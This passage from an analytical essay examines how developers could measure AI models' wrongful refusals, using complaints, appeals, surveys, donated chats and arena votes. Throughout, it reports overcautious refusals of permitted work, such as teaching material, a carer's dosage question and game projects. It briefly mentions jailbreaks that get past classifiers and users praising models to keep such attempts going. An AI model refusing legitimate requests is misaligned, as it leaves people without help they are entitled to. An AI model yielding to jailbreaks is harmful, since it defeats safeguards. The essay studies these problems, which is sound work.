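Dai and colleagues acknowledge that reports may be too noisy or biased to use, and that people may try to manipulate the system, for example by "review bombing", in which a crowd floods a site with hostile reviews. They reply that the severity of these problems depends on the design and can only be learned from a working system.

A second wave of complaints in Claude Code's tracker shows how noisy individual reports can be. In late October 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code telling Opus 5.5 not to recreate specific existing games. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* describes an influx of issues about refused game projects. It notes that some may have come from people with bad intentions, though at least one came from an established developer.

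One detailed complaint came from a business that makes digital versions of board wargames for individual clients. Its operator first called the work "licensed", then acknowledged that the games' publishers had not authorised it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Limits Claude Code From Recreating Video Games*. Other complaints were about cybersecurity safeguards, not the new instruction. A simple count of the issues would have combined two causes and included at least one refusal that Anthropic may have intended.

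The timing of the reports still raised a doubt about the cause of the refusals that one person's report couldn't have raised. Tom's Hardware considered whether Anthropic's October 6 cybersecurity access rules were responsible, but found it odd that complaints had begun only in the last week of the month.

Deliberate gaming is a more serious threat to a safety filter than to most products, because people who want to misuse the model benefit if the developer loosens the filter. It may take only a few of them, since in the example of the life scientists, 16 false reports would turn an expected four into 20. A developer could expose invented blocks by checking each report against its logs, but it would still have to deal with real blocks of harmful requests that the sender describes as harmless. The test also assumes that reports arrive independently, but 20 complaints prompted by one popular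 post are closer to a single piece of evidence.

People may also not report at all, because it is too much work or they don't know they can. Suppose the 10,000 wrongful refusals in the example occur every month. If 2% of the affected users report, the administrator receives 200 reports a month. If 0.1% do, collecting 200 takes 20 months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Dai and colleagues point to research on incentives and interface design that could increase reporting. They also suggest paying for reports that turn out to be valid, although payment could also attract bad reports.

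Dai and colleagues' answer to the last problem, that the results may not oblige anyone to act, is their least satisfying. YouTube responded publicly to Mozilla's study but never confirmed that it had changed its recommendations because of it. A developer that runs its own reporting system can keep embarrassing findings to itself. An independent administrator would be more likely to publish them, but such projects often depend on grants and disappear when the money runs out. Dai and colleagues admit they can't guarantee a way around these failures, and they ask policymakers to look for legal or political pressure that would help.

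Anthropic still responded to the October complaints case by case. Addy Osmani, a member of its technical staff, confirmed the game rule and invited users to send him any refusals of their own work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*. He promised that Anthropic would keep adjusting the rule but didn't say how many wrongful refusals would lead to a change.

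## Who decides that a refusal was wrong

Before Osmani could count wrongful refusals, he would have to decide which of the refusals users sent him were wrongful. Every false positive rate has the same problem, because someone or something has to judge which requests were harmless.

Suppose a computer security teacher asks a chatbot to write a small web shop with a flaw hidden in its login page, plus a worked solution showing students how to break in. A filter blocks the request. The teacher, someone applying the developer's policy, a security expert and an automated grader could each judge whether the block was wrong, and their judgments would probably differ.

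### Four rulings on one request

The teacher would call the block a mistake, because she knows that the shop is imaginary and that her students will run it on classroom computers. But she wants the answer, and she can't see how many would-be intruders send similar requests.

If refusals are judged by the developer's policy, whether a refusal was wrong depends on the developer. Anthropic classifies cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 as benign, ambiguous or harmful, and its classifiers block both ambiguous and harmful requests. Ambiguous requests clearly concern cybersecurity but could have a defensive purpose, such as finding vulnerabilities. A request for a worked solution for breaking into a login page is at least ambiguous, so Anthropic would probably consider the block correct. Google's policy lets the company make exceptions for educational purposes, according to ConductAtlas' *Google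 Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a third-party summary. The same refusal could therefore be an error at Google, although the exceptions are at Google's discretion.

A security expert would probably side with the teacher if the flaw is standard textbook material and the solution wouldn't work on a modern website, but might not if the solution could also be used to break into thousands of real online shops. But expert review is slow and expensive, and an expert who sees only the text still has to guess whether the sender is a teacher.

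An automated grader can judge millions of requests, but its rulings depend on its instructions. It would approve the block if instructed to check whether the text could help an intruder, but might not if instructed to allow ordinary teaching material. As with Clio's concern ratings, the grader may also make the same mistakes as the filter, especially if Anthropic uses Claude as the grader. The company's classifiers are themselves Claude models that it has prompted or specially trained to detect policy violations, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

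### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers have a safety margin, which means they block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe. The margin reduces the number of harmful requests that the filter misses and limits the damage from a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. An attacker who gets slightly past the filter may reach only the probably harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic thinks this happened with the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5, because it exposed only routine defensive work that several weaker models could also do. If the retrained classifier now blocks a user's routine defensive work, the user could fairly complain that the work was harmless, and Anthropic's own account would support the complaint.

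A simple calculation shows why a developer might choose to block harmless requests. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of answering a harmful request and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If *H* is 1,000 times *C*, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. About 999 in 1,000 requests just above that threshold are harmless, and the users who complain about those blocks are right, even though the filter worked as designed. But outsiders can't easily check *H* or *p*, so a developer could defend almost any margin by assuming enormous harm.

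### Three kinds of complaint

The teacher might have several requests blocked in one afternoon, for different reasons. The examples below are only illustrations, because developers draw the exact boundaries differently.

| Kind of complaint | Blocked request | Did the filter work as designed? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification error | A quiz on choosing strong passwords | No | Correct the rules or training data and retrain the filter |
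| Deliberate margin | An explanation of why a login page should limit password guesses | Yes | Build a more accurate filter that needs a smaller margin, or offer fallback or verified access |
| Disagreement with the policy | The web shop with its break-in solution | Yes | Change the policy, or exempt security teachers |

To separate a filter's errors from blocks caused only by its safety margin, a developer could rerun each blocked harmless request at the threshold it would use with no margin. If the filter still blocks a password quiz, for example, it has misclassified the quiz. If the quiz now gets through, only the margin had stopped it. Users can't run this test because they don't control the threshold.

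Choosing the wrong remedy can make things worse. If engineers treat every margin complaint as an error and retrain the filter to allow those requests, they will gradually remove the margin without anyone deciding to accept the extra risk. Giving the teacher verified access because of the password quiz would leave the error in place for everyone else. Anthropic also uses the term "false positives" for margin blocks, so a fall in its false positives could mean that the classifier has become more accurate or that the company has accepted more risk.

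Another possible remedy is to let users decide borderline cases. In *Recourse for Reclamation*, Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) tested this with a filter for offensive language that gave each chatbot answer a score from 0 to 1. The system showed answers below 0.35, withheld those at 0.7 or above, and let the user decide about the rest. Thirty volunteers from Google DeepMind each tried this version and an ordinary filter with a single threshold.

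In the 27 usable results, participants always chose to see the answer when the system offered it. The system's average usability score was 66.8 out of 100, compared with 58.9 for the ordinary filter, but participants found it hard to use the choices to change the chatbot's output. The volunteers came from internal groups interested in responsible AI, so they weren't typical users. Letting users decide also works best when they are the ones at risk, as when someone reasonably accepts the risk of reading an insult. Someone planning a break-in shouldn't get to decide whether a break-in guide is safe.

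### How often people agree

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the 20 volunteers who judged about half of OR-Bench's supposedly benign hard prompts to be harmful also rated five models' answers to the sampled prompts. For each of the 2,500 pairs of prompts and answers, they judged whether the prompt was harmful, whether the model had refused it, and whether the answer was harmful. They could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure", and "not sure" counted as half a vote. A refusal counted as wrongful if most volunteers thought that the prompt was harmless and that the model had refused it.

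The volunteers also disagreed with benchmark labels in the other direction. Llama 3.1's refusals of about 11% of the "toxic" prompts sampled from XSTest, another test set, counted as wrongful because most volunteers considered those prompts harmless.

The volunteers often disagreed with each other too. They split evenly over a request for help making a convincing replica of a university degree "for a prop or display", because some suspected diploma fraud. Their overall agreement was 0.552 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If two volunteers would agree by chance half the time, that score means they agreed about 78% of the time.

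For nearly a third of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard set, 40% to 60% of the votes were for "harmful". Another panel could easily have reversed many of those verdicts. If 45% of all potential raters would call a prompt harmful, a random panel of 20 has about a 25% chance of producing a majority for "harmful". Giving such a prompt a single label in a benchmark hides this uncertainty, as does marking a user's complaint simply as right or wrong.

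Zhang and colleagues also compared automated graders with the volunteers. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated how many people would consider each prompt harmful and was off by an average of 38 percentage points. On whether a model had answered the prompt, it was off by 50 points, so always guessing 50% would have done about as well or better. Part of that second gap may come from different questions, since the researchers' own grader was asked whether the answer met the requirements of the request, while the volunteers were asked whether the model had refused. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may do better.

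The researchers trained their own grader on the volunteers' answers, and it was off by only 9 points on harmfulness. That figure probably understates its error. Each prompt appeared five times, once with each model's answer, and the researchers split the prompt-answer pairs at random between training and testing. Nearly every test prompt would therefore have appeared in the training data with another model's answer. The grader also learned the opinions of just 20 people, whom the researchers treated as having comparable expertise, so it might not agree with a panel of security teachers.

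### What users judge when a model refuses

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied how people rate refusals when they know the reason for the request. They recruited 480 people in the United States through the paid-study site Prolific. Each participant sent two requests to each of four simulated chatbots, and the researchers assigned a benign motive to one request and a malicious motive to the other. For example, a participant might ask how companies prevent network intrusions, either as an IT specialist protecting an employer or as a hacker trying to get past the defences. The researchers used only requests for which at least five of six earlier annotators had agreed about the motive.

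GPT-4o had written five possible responses to each request in advance:

- a bare refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a refusal that offered related information
- a deliberately vague answer
- a full answer

For half the participants, the chatbots answered the benign requests fully and refused the malicious ones in one of the other four ways. For the rest, the chatbots did the opposite. Participants rated each response on several seven-point scales, giving 3,840 sets of ratings.

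The type of response explained 21.9% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the response, and the motive behind the request explained 0.04%. Whether the chatbot answered benign requests and refused malicious ones explained only 1.3%. On average, participants rated a refusal without an explanation 2.36 points below a full answer. The gap was 1.45 points for a refusal with an explanation and 0.62 for a vague answer.

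These results suggest that complaints partly reflect how a model refuses. A developer could probably reduce complaints by having its model explain its refusals, even if the model made just as many mistakes. Zheng and colleagues recommend the vague answers because participants disliked them least. But those answers don't reveal that the model is withholding anything, so a teacher who received one might conclude that the model was bad at security and never report a wrongful refusal.

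The study probably understates how much people care about intent. Participants were playing a role, and the researchers couldn't check whether they kept to it. The requests were also mild enough to answer safely whatever the motive. A participant might ask how vaccines work in order to write a misleading speech, but a good explanation would do little harm. People might judge a refusal very differently if a malicious user wanted a working virus.

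### Why complaints shouldn't become training labels

Some complaints may come from people who want to misuse the model, so a developer who labels every request in a complaint as harmless could retrain the filter on wrong labels. If a filter blocks 950 harmless requests and 50 harmful ones, and users complain about 2% of the harmless requests and 40% of the harmful ones, the developer gets 19 complaints about harmless requests and 20 about harmful ones. Just over half of the new labels would then be wrong, even though only 5% of the blocked requests were harmful.

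Even if the complaints were honest, a developer that trained the filter on them alone would make it steadily more permissive. They contain requests that the filter should allow, but none of the harmful requests that it missed.

Complaints can still help reviewers decide which blocks to examine, and the reviewers can then supply the labels.

Developers can also penalise people who abuse the complaints process. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) warns that "manifestly unfounded notices" may lead to action against the sender. Large online platforms use a similar power under the European Union's Digital Services Act. They suspended people about 1.65 million times for unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post based on the platforms' official reports. YouTube made about 92% of those suspensions. Penalising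 complaints too readily would also discourage honest users, especially those who can't tell whether a block was an error or part of the margin.

### What appeals can show

An appeal is better evidence than a complaint because someone reviews the original decision and records a verdict. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it reverses. The latest figures are in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and earlier ones are in *Platform Security* (2025) and the August 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*.

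| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals / appeals | Reversals / bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, bans rose about eightfold from the previous six months, and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, but its reviewers may also have become more lenient, or more people with good cases may have appealed. The figures may also cover different kinds of ban, since both 2025 pages mention only violations of the Usage Policy, while the 2026 editions add breaches of the terms of service and the rules on supported regions.

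Anthropic reversed 10.6% of the bans that users appealed, but only 3.5% of banned users appealed, so that rate may not hold for all bans. If the other bans were wrong equally often, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. That estimate is probably too high, since people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. The reversed bans were 0.37% of all bans, which would be the error rate only if every wrongly banned user had appealed and won.

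The number of reversals depends on three things:

reversals = wrongful bans × share of those users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed

If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and 80% of them won, 42,000 reversals would imply 105,000 wrongful bans, or 0.9% of the total. If a tenth appealed and half of those won, the figure would be 840,000, or 7.4%. The published figures are compatible with both. Some appeals may also have been undecided at the end of June, which would make the reversal rate among decided appeals higher than 10.6%.

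Bans are also only loosely related to wrongful refusals. According to its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, Anthropic can ban someone for creating an account from an unsupported location, and that person may never have sent a suspicious request. The teacher's blocked request wouldn't appear in these figures unless Anthropic also banned her account.

Other developers are harder to compare. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government requests and child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, but none for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* refers readers to separate spreadsheets for complaint data. According to the letter, OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, so its totals wouldn't match Anthropic's count of bans. OpenAI has said that a person reviews appeals against closed accounts. Google's *Generative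 AI Prohibited Use Policy* offers an appeal to people whose accounts Google has restricted, and Microsoft has described limiting or suspending accounts that break the terms of Copilot and Image Creator.

Social networks and online shops publish much more about appeals. Maynard found that large platforms in the EU reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million internal complaints with a reported outcome in the second half of 2025. The rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. This range suggests that reversal rates depend heavily on the kind of decision and who appeals it, so we can't tell from Anthropic's 10.6% whether its bans are more accurate than TikTok's.

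Anthropic and these platforms were reviewing their own decisions. EU users can also take disputes with platforms to independent bodies, which decided 7,770 cases in the same six months and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them. That percentage doesn't measure how often platforms were wrong, because users can win by default without anyone outside the platform examining the content. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026), platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content the centre needs for a review in most account-suspension cases. The centre then issues a default decision in the user's favour, as RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, has reported.

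## Who reports and who stays silent

Only 3.5% of the users Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 appealed. Wrongful refusals probably draw complaints even less often, because someone with a blocked question can reword it, ask another chatbot or give up, whereas a banned user loses the account. None of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Meta appears to have published its reporting rate, the share of people encountering an error who report it.

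If some groups report much more than others, the reports mostly describe those groups' problems. A low reporting rate would still produce a roughly representative, though small, set of reports if it were the same for everyone.

### Where an error drops out of the record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public database of AI incidents as a funnel. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise it as a failure of an AI system and keep a record. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. The researchers mainly had newsworthy harms in mind, such as car crashes, but a wrongful refusal can drop out at the same stages.

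Suppose a man who looks after his elderly father asks a chatbot what dose of a sedative would be dangerous, and the chatbot wrongly withholds the answer. If it replies vaguely instead of openly refusing, he may not notice the refusal. If he does notice, he may blame his own wording or a bad connection, close the window without saving the conversation, or decide that complaining isn't worth the trouble. Even if he clicks thumbs-down, the company may count it as a complaint about a poor answer, and a form for reporting security flaws wouldn't cover his case.

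Mengesha and colleagues argue that the biases at these stages multiply. The table below illustrates this with invented figures for programmers and everyone else. Each percentage is the share of errors remaining after the previous stage that also survive the current one.

| Stage | Programmers | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| The user notices the error | 80% | 50% |
| The user attributes it to the AI system | 80% | 50% |
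| A record survives | 80% | 50% |
| The user reports it | 25% | 5% |
| The company captures the report as a wrongful refusal | 80% | 80% |
| **Errors that reach the record** | **about 10%** | **0.5%** |

The two groups differ by at most a factor of five at any one stage, but an error affecting a programmer is about 20 times as likely to be recorded as one affecting someone in the other group. A company that compared only how readily the two groups use its feedback button would find the fivefold gap but miss the differences at other stages.

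A case study by Mengesha and colleagues suggests how many cases can go unrecorded. Using OpenAI's published user figures, they estimated that in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024, Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database, which collects mostly news reports, had two matching entries for that year, both about the most serious kind of case, in which the person had died. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. But even if it is a hundred times too high, the database recorded fewer than one case in 10,000.

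The same case study shows how a database can misrepresent a trend. Matching entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, so someone who counted only entries would have concluded that the problem had become six times worse. Over the same period, the estimated number of bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%. This improvement is uncertain, since the researchers' simulation gave a weight of only 58.6% to the conclusion that harm per conversation had fallen while use had grown.

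### How a tenth of the errors can produce most of the reports

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, 10% of whom are programmers, and in one month it wrongly refuses 2% of each group once. Programmers report 10% of the errors they encounter and other users report 0.5% of theirs, as in the table of stages.

| | Programmers | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
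| Wrongly refused | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Reports | 200 | 90 | 290 |
| Share of the errors | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Share of the reports | 69% | 31% | 100% |

Programmers file 69% of the reports but experience only 10% of the wrongful refusals. If the company set its priorities by counting reports, its engineers would spend most of their time on blocked code. Eliminating every wrongful refusal of a programmer would cut reports by 69%, which would look like a large improvement, but it would cut wrongful refusals by only 10%. Reports would fall by just 31% if the engineers instead eliminated the other 90% of wrongful refusals.

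The reports can still help engineers find faults. The counts are misleading only as a guide to how common each fault is.

Mengesha and colleagues hope to avoid part of this problem by comparing two periods, because a constant bias tends to cancel out. This works only if the mix of users also stays constant. If programmers grew from 10% to 20% of the million users, they would file 400 reports and everyone else would file 80. The total would rise from 290 to 480, or by about two-thirds, even if neither the filter nor anyone's willingness to report changed.

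### Meng's identity

A company might try to avoid relying on complaints by asking all of its users whether the chatbot had wrongly refused them in the past month. Users who had been refused might be more eager to answer, so the survey could still be misleading. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the resulting error, meaning the average among the people who respond minus the average in the whole population:

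error = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population that responds. The outcome is what the survey measures, in this case 1 for a user who was wrongly refused and 0 for anyone else. Its standard deviation, σ, measures how much it varies between people. ρ is the correlation between responding and the outcome. It is zero if wrongly refused users are as likely to respond as others, and positive if they are more likely to.

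The formula follows from the definition of a correlation. If we also code responding as 1 and not responding as 0, the covariance between responding and the outcome equals *f* times the error. It also equals ρ × √(*f*(1 − *f*)) × σ, the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. Setting these two expressions equal and dividing by *f* gives Meng's identity. The identity holds regardless of why people respond, provided they answer correctly.

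Suppose the true share of refused users is 2%, 1% of users respond, and the correlation is 0.01. The standard deviation is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14, so the error is

0.01 × √(0.99 / 0.01) × 0.14 = 0.01 × 9.95 × 0.14 = 0.014.

The survey would therefore put the share of refused users at about 3.4% instead of 2%.

Even a correlation of 0.01 means a noticeable difference in behaviour. Of the million users, 10,000 respond, and about 339 of those were wrongly refused. That is 1.7% of the 20,000 wrongly refused users, compared with just under 1% of everyone else. Refused users are thus about 1.7 times as likely to respond, which seems quite plausible for people with a grievance.

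#### Why more responses may not help

The company could not detect this error from the usual margin of error. With 10,000 responses, the 95% confidence interval around 3.4% runs from about 3.0% to 3.8%, which excludes the true value. If the chatbot had 100 million users and 1% of them responded, the interval would be a tenth as wide and the company would be more confident in its estimate, but the estimate would still be off by 1.4 points.

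In this example, the 10,000 volunteers are about as informative as a random sample of 100 users, which would have the same typical error of 1.4 points. Meng similarly estimated that, in surveys before the 2016 US presidential election, a correlation of about 0.005 in magnitude made some 2.3 million responses, from about 1% of eligible voters, only as informative as a random sample of about 400 people.

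The identity also applies to complaints. Only people who believe they were refused would complain, so the population is the 20,000 people who were wrongly refused, and the outcome is whether someone is a programmer. In the earlier example, 1.45% of these people report, and programmers are 69% of the reporters but 10% of everyone wrongly refused. The correlation between reporting and being a programmer is therefore about 0.24, far higher than the 0.01 in the survey example.

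Nobody can calculate the correlation ρ from the responses alone, because it depends on people who didn't respond, so the formula can't correct a survey by itself. But a company can use the formula to work out how small ρ would have to be for the result to be trustworthy. To keep the error in the survey example below 0.2 points, for instance, ρ would have to be below about 0.0014.

#### Three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination

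The 2021 US vaccination campaign was an unusually good test of large surveys because health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count of adults who had received at least one dose.

The largest survey, which Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group ran with Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021, it overestimated the vaccination rate by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, overestimated it by 14 points. The smallest, a weekly online poll by Axios and Ipsos with about 1,000 responses, gave reliable estimates. Its organisers had used standard survey methods to recruit a panel that included people without internet access.

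Meng's identity shows how little selection such a large mistake requires. The Facebook survey's weekly respondents were about 0.1% of American adults, so the square root in the formula is about 32. The standard deviation of vaccination status was about 0.5. An error of 0.17 therefore needs a correlation of only

0.17 / (32 × 0.5) ≈ 0.01.

Bradley and colleagues calculated that by April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of about ten people, even though its organisers had weighted the responses to match the population's age and gender.

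A chatbot company that surveyed its users could make the same mistake without finding out, because nobody publishes an official count of wrongful refusals to compare against. The vaccine survey included too many vaccinated people, but a survey about refusals might include too many aggrieved users, or too few if it went mainly to loyal customers.

### Who donates conversations

People who donate their conversations are also self-selected. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on how they differ from other users, because it surveyed both donors and non-donors. The participants were 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a site where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. Everyone received $4 for completing the survey and could earn another $20 by donating chat histories, but only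 237 people (21%) donated.

The researchers then estimated how each trait was related to the odds of donating while holding the other traits constant. The odds are the probability of donating divided by the probability of not donating.

| Trait | Coefficient | Odds of donating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| More intensive use (per point on the scale) | −0.57 | 0.57 |
| Being single | 0.40 | 1.49 |
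| More willingness to confide in chatbots (per point) | 0.38 | 1.46 |
| Longer use of the site (per point) | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| Higher well-being (per point) | −0.19 | 0.83 |

The paper is inconsistent about the strongest of these effects. Its text describes donors as more intensive users, but according to the table and its caption, more intensive users were less likely to donate. The confidence interval is entirely negative (−0.75 to −0.38), so the text is probably wrong. Donors may still have been heavier users in a simple comparison, which, unlike the table, would not control for how long people have used the site or whether they confide in chatbots. Long-time users and people who confide in chatbots may also use them more intensively.

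If heavy users are less likely to donate, a donated collection will underrepresent the people who send the most requests and so have the most chances to encounter a wrongful refusal. It could understate refusals per person even if the share of refused requests in it were accurate. But the finding that heavy users donate less comes from one companion site and may not hold for people who use a chatbot to write code.

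Donors also chose which chats to share and could redact them. Refusals often concern subjects that people would rather keep private, so donors may leave out the most relevant conversations. Donors had to install a browser extension and export a file, which the researchers think favoured people comfortable with technology.

One of the study's main findings was that more intensive chatbot use went with higher well-being. Across the whole survey, the coefficient was 0.27 when the researchers also accounted for each person's main reason for using chatbots. In the analysis of donated chats, which used the chat histories to measure companionship, the coefficient was −0.08 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Differences between people who donated chats and those who didn't may explain the change, but so could the smaller sample and the different measure of companionship.

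#### When almost everyone agrees to donate

People are sometimes more willing to share their conversations. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, built a chatbot that answered questions about upcoming Swiss referendums. When asked after using it, 91.7% of the 205 participants agreed to donate their anonymised conversation to train an open-source model. Some saw a label that summarised how the project would use the data, and some could restrict those uses, but neither feature detectably changed how many people donated. Participants who could set limits often did so.

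The gap between 21% and 91.7% is probably due largely to what the researchers asked for. The Swiss participants donated a conversation they had just had for a study. It went to a non-commercial project, and they had no file to export. The Character.AI users were handing over months or years of private chats, many of them romantic or about personal troubles. A company might therefore get a better response by asking people for a single refused exchange than by asking for a whole history. The 91.7% excludes people who had declined to join the study, so it doesn't measure how willing the Swiss public is to donate.

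#### What researchers discard

Researchers may also discard donated conversations after receiving them. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, started with 553 donated transcripts from Character.AI and Replika, another companion service, and warned that the donors had chosen what to share. They then removed transcripts that were too short and roleplay that had nothing to do with the user's real identity, which left 145. This filter removed 80% of the Character.AI transcripts and 18% of those from Replika, so Replika made up a much larger share of the final collection.

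Those criteria made sense for a study of how chatbots treat vulnerable people, but they would distort a study of wrongful refusals. A conversation is likely to be very short if a filter blocks the first question, and people often complain about false alarms in fiction and roleplay. Researchers who reused the cleaned collection could easily conclude that refusals were rare.

A few donors can also dominate the remaining data. Replika's 47 transcripts contain 26,492 turns, with a median of 30 but a mean of 564 because a few are very long. A refusal rate per turn would mostly describe those few conversations, so Chu and colleagues counted conversations rather than turns for some analyses.

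### Feedback and votes on refusals

People also react to answers within a conversation, for instance by thanking the chatbot or asking it to correct a chart. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found no sign that refusals attract many complaints of this kind. They used two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M (which came from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena). From each, they took 1,000 model responses that had drawn positive feedback, 1,000 that had drawn negative feedback and 1,000 at random.

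Refusals made up about 2.5% of the responses in LMSYS and less than 1% in WildChat, and the rate did not differ meaningfully between the three groups. Liu and colleagues conclude that users tend to comment on unsatisfactory answers rather than on refusals. This would make negative comments in a company's logs a poor guide to where its filter goes wrong.

The study could have missed a moderate difference, though. At a rate of 2.5%, each group contains about 25 refusals, so chance alone could produce a gap of about 1.4 percentage points between two groups. The researchers also used a model to identify the feedback, and its mistakes blur any real difference between the groups. In a test on conversations that people had fully labelled, the model found only about 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and about 39% of the messages it picked contained none. The refusal rates also include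 refusals of harmful requests, which may have provoked different reactions from wrongful refusals.

Silence after a refusal is also hard to interpret. Users can leave feedback in a conversation only by sending another message. If the man with the sedative question closes the window and phones a pharmacist, the refusal will look like the end of an ordinary conversation in the log. Liu and colleagues found that in longer conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, but those messages came from people who thought it worth continuing.

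#### Praise from people seeking forbidden answers

Liu and colleagues also found that, in both collections, prompts whose answers drew positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random prompts. In the examples they read, users tended to praise a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. In LMSYS, many of the prompts that drew praise were jailbreak attempts, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue.

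Praise, like complaints, is a risky training signal because some of it comes from people trying to misuse the model. But the effect on average toxicity was small, so most praise may well be innocent.

#### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Votes give a very different impression from comments. *LLM Content Moderation and User Preferences* (Pasch, 2025) studied nearly 50,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where visitors see two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. It separated refusals on ethical grounds from those due to a lack of ability or information. Visitors chose ethical refusals about a quarter as often as ordinary answers. They chose refusals more often when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as a request for illegal content.

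Pasch's result and that of Liu and colleagues are compatible. A voter who sees one model refuse a question and another answer it can vote for the answer with one click. A user with a single chatbot sees no alternative and has to write a message to object. People can strongly dislike refusals and still rarely say so, which is a reason not to treat a lack of complaints as approval.

Correct refusals lose votes on Chatbot Arena too, because someone who asks for a forbidden answer will naturally prefer the model that supplies it. The votes therefore don't measure wrongful refusals. Visitors also come to test models, some to see what they can get a model to do, so their prompts probably include more deliberate provocations than the prompts a nurse or a programmer writes in ordinary work.

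### A few people who report a great deal

Voluntary reporting systems often depend on a few enthusiasts. Mengesha and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions by 2026. Of these, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 (84%), and an unknown number of anonymous people had sent the rest. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found a similar imbalance in an earlier copy of the database. Most people had submitted one report, while a handful had each submitted hundreds. The most prolific were current or former editors of the database.

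Most contributors come across incidents by chance in articles, which they then submit. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a few dozen people happen to read, and in which languages. Mengesha and colleagues expect it to favour sudden, dramatic harms to articulate English speakers over slow or diffuse ones. Wrongful refusals are undramatic, so such a database would record very few of them, however common they were.

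Prolific reporters can be useful because their reports are more consistent. An editor who files hundreds of reports probably applies the same definition each time, while hundreds of strangers would not. In a database of refusals, a security researcher who reported every false alarm for a year would create a consistent record of the false alarms in one person's work. But if that researcher filed 100 of the 290 reports in the programmer example, a simple count would give that one user more weight than all the non-programmers combined, who filed 90.

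A report's influence may also depend on who was harmed. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organisations receive more substantial responses than individual users. Microsoft, for example, published a blog post after one incident that harmed users but opened an internal inquiry after one that harmed an organisation. The evidence is weak because only 48 incidents had a tagged response and the harms differed in other ways. If the pattern is real, companies that buy access to a model may get their false alarms fixed sooner than individual subscribers, which would give individuals another reason not to report.

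### People who left or never started

Some users leave the service after a wrongful refusal. Suppose 2% of a million users are wrongly refused in a month, and 30% of them leave, compared with 5% of everyone else. Of the 945,000 people who remain, 14,000 were wrongly refused, or about 1.5%. Even if the company surveyed every remaining user and they all answered truthfully, it would underestimate the rate of wrongful refusals by about a quarter. A survey can therefore err in either direction, depending on whether refused users mostly stay and complain or mostly leave.

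The company would still have the departed users' requests in its own logs, unless it had deleted them. Outside researchers have less information. In WildChat, most users appear only once, and the collection doesn't show whether a refusal drove them away.

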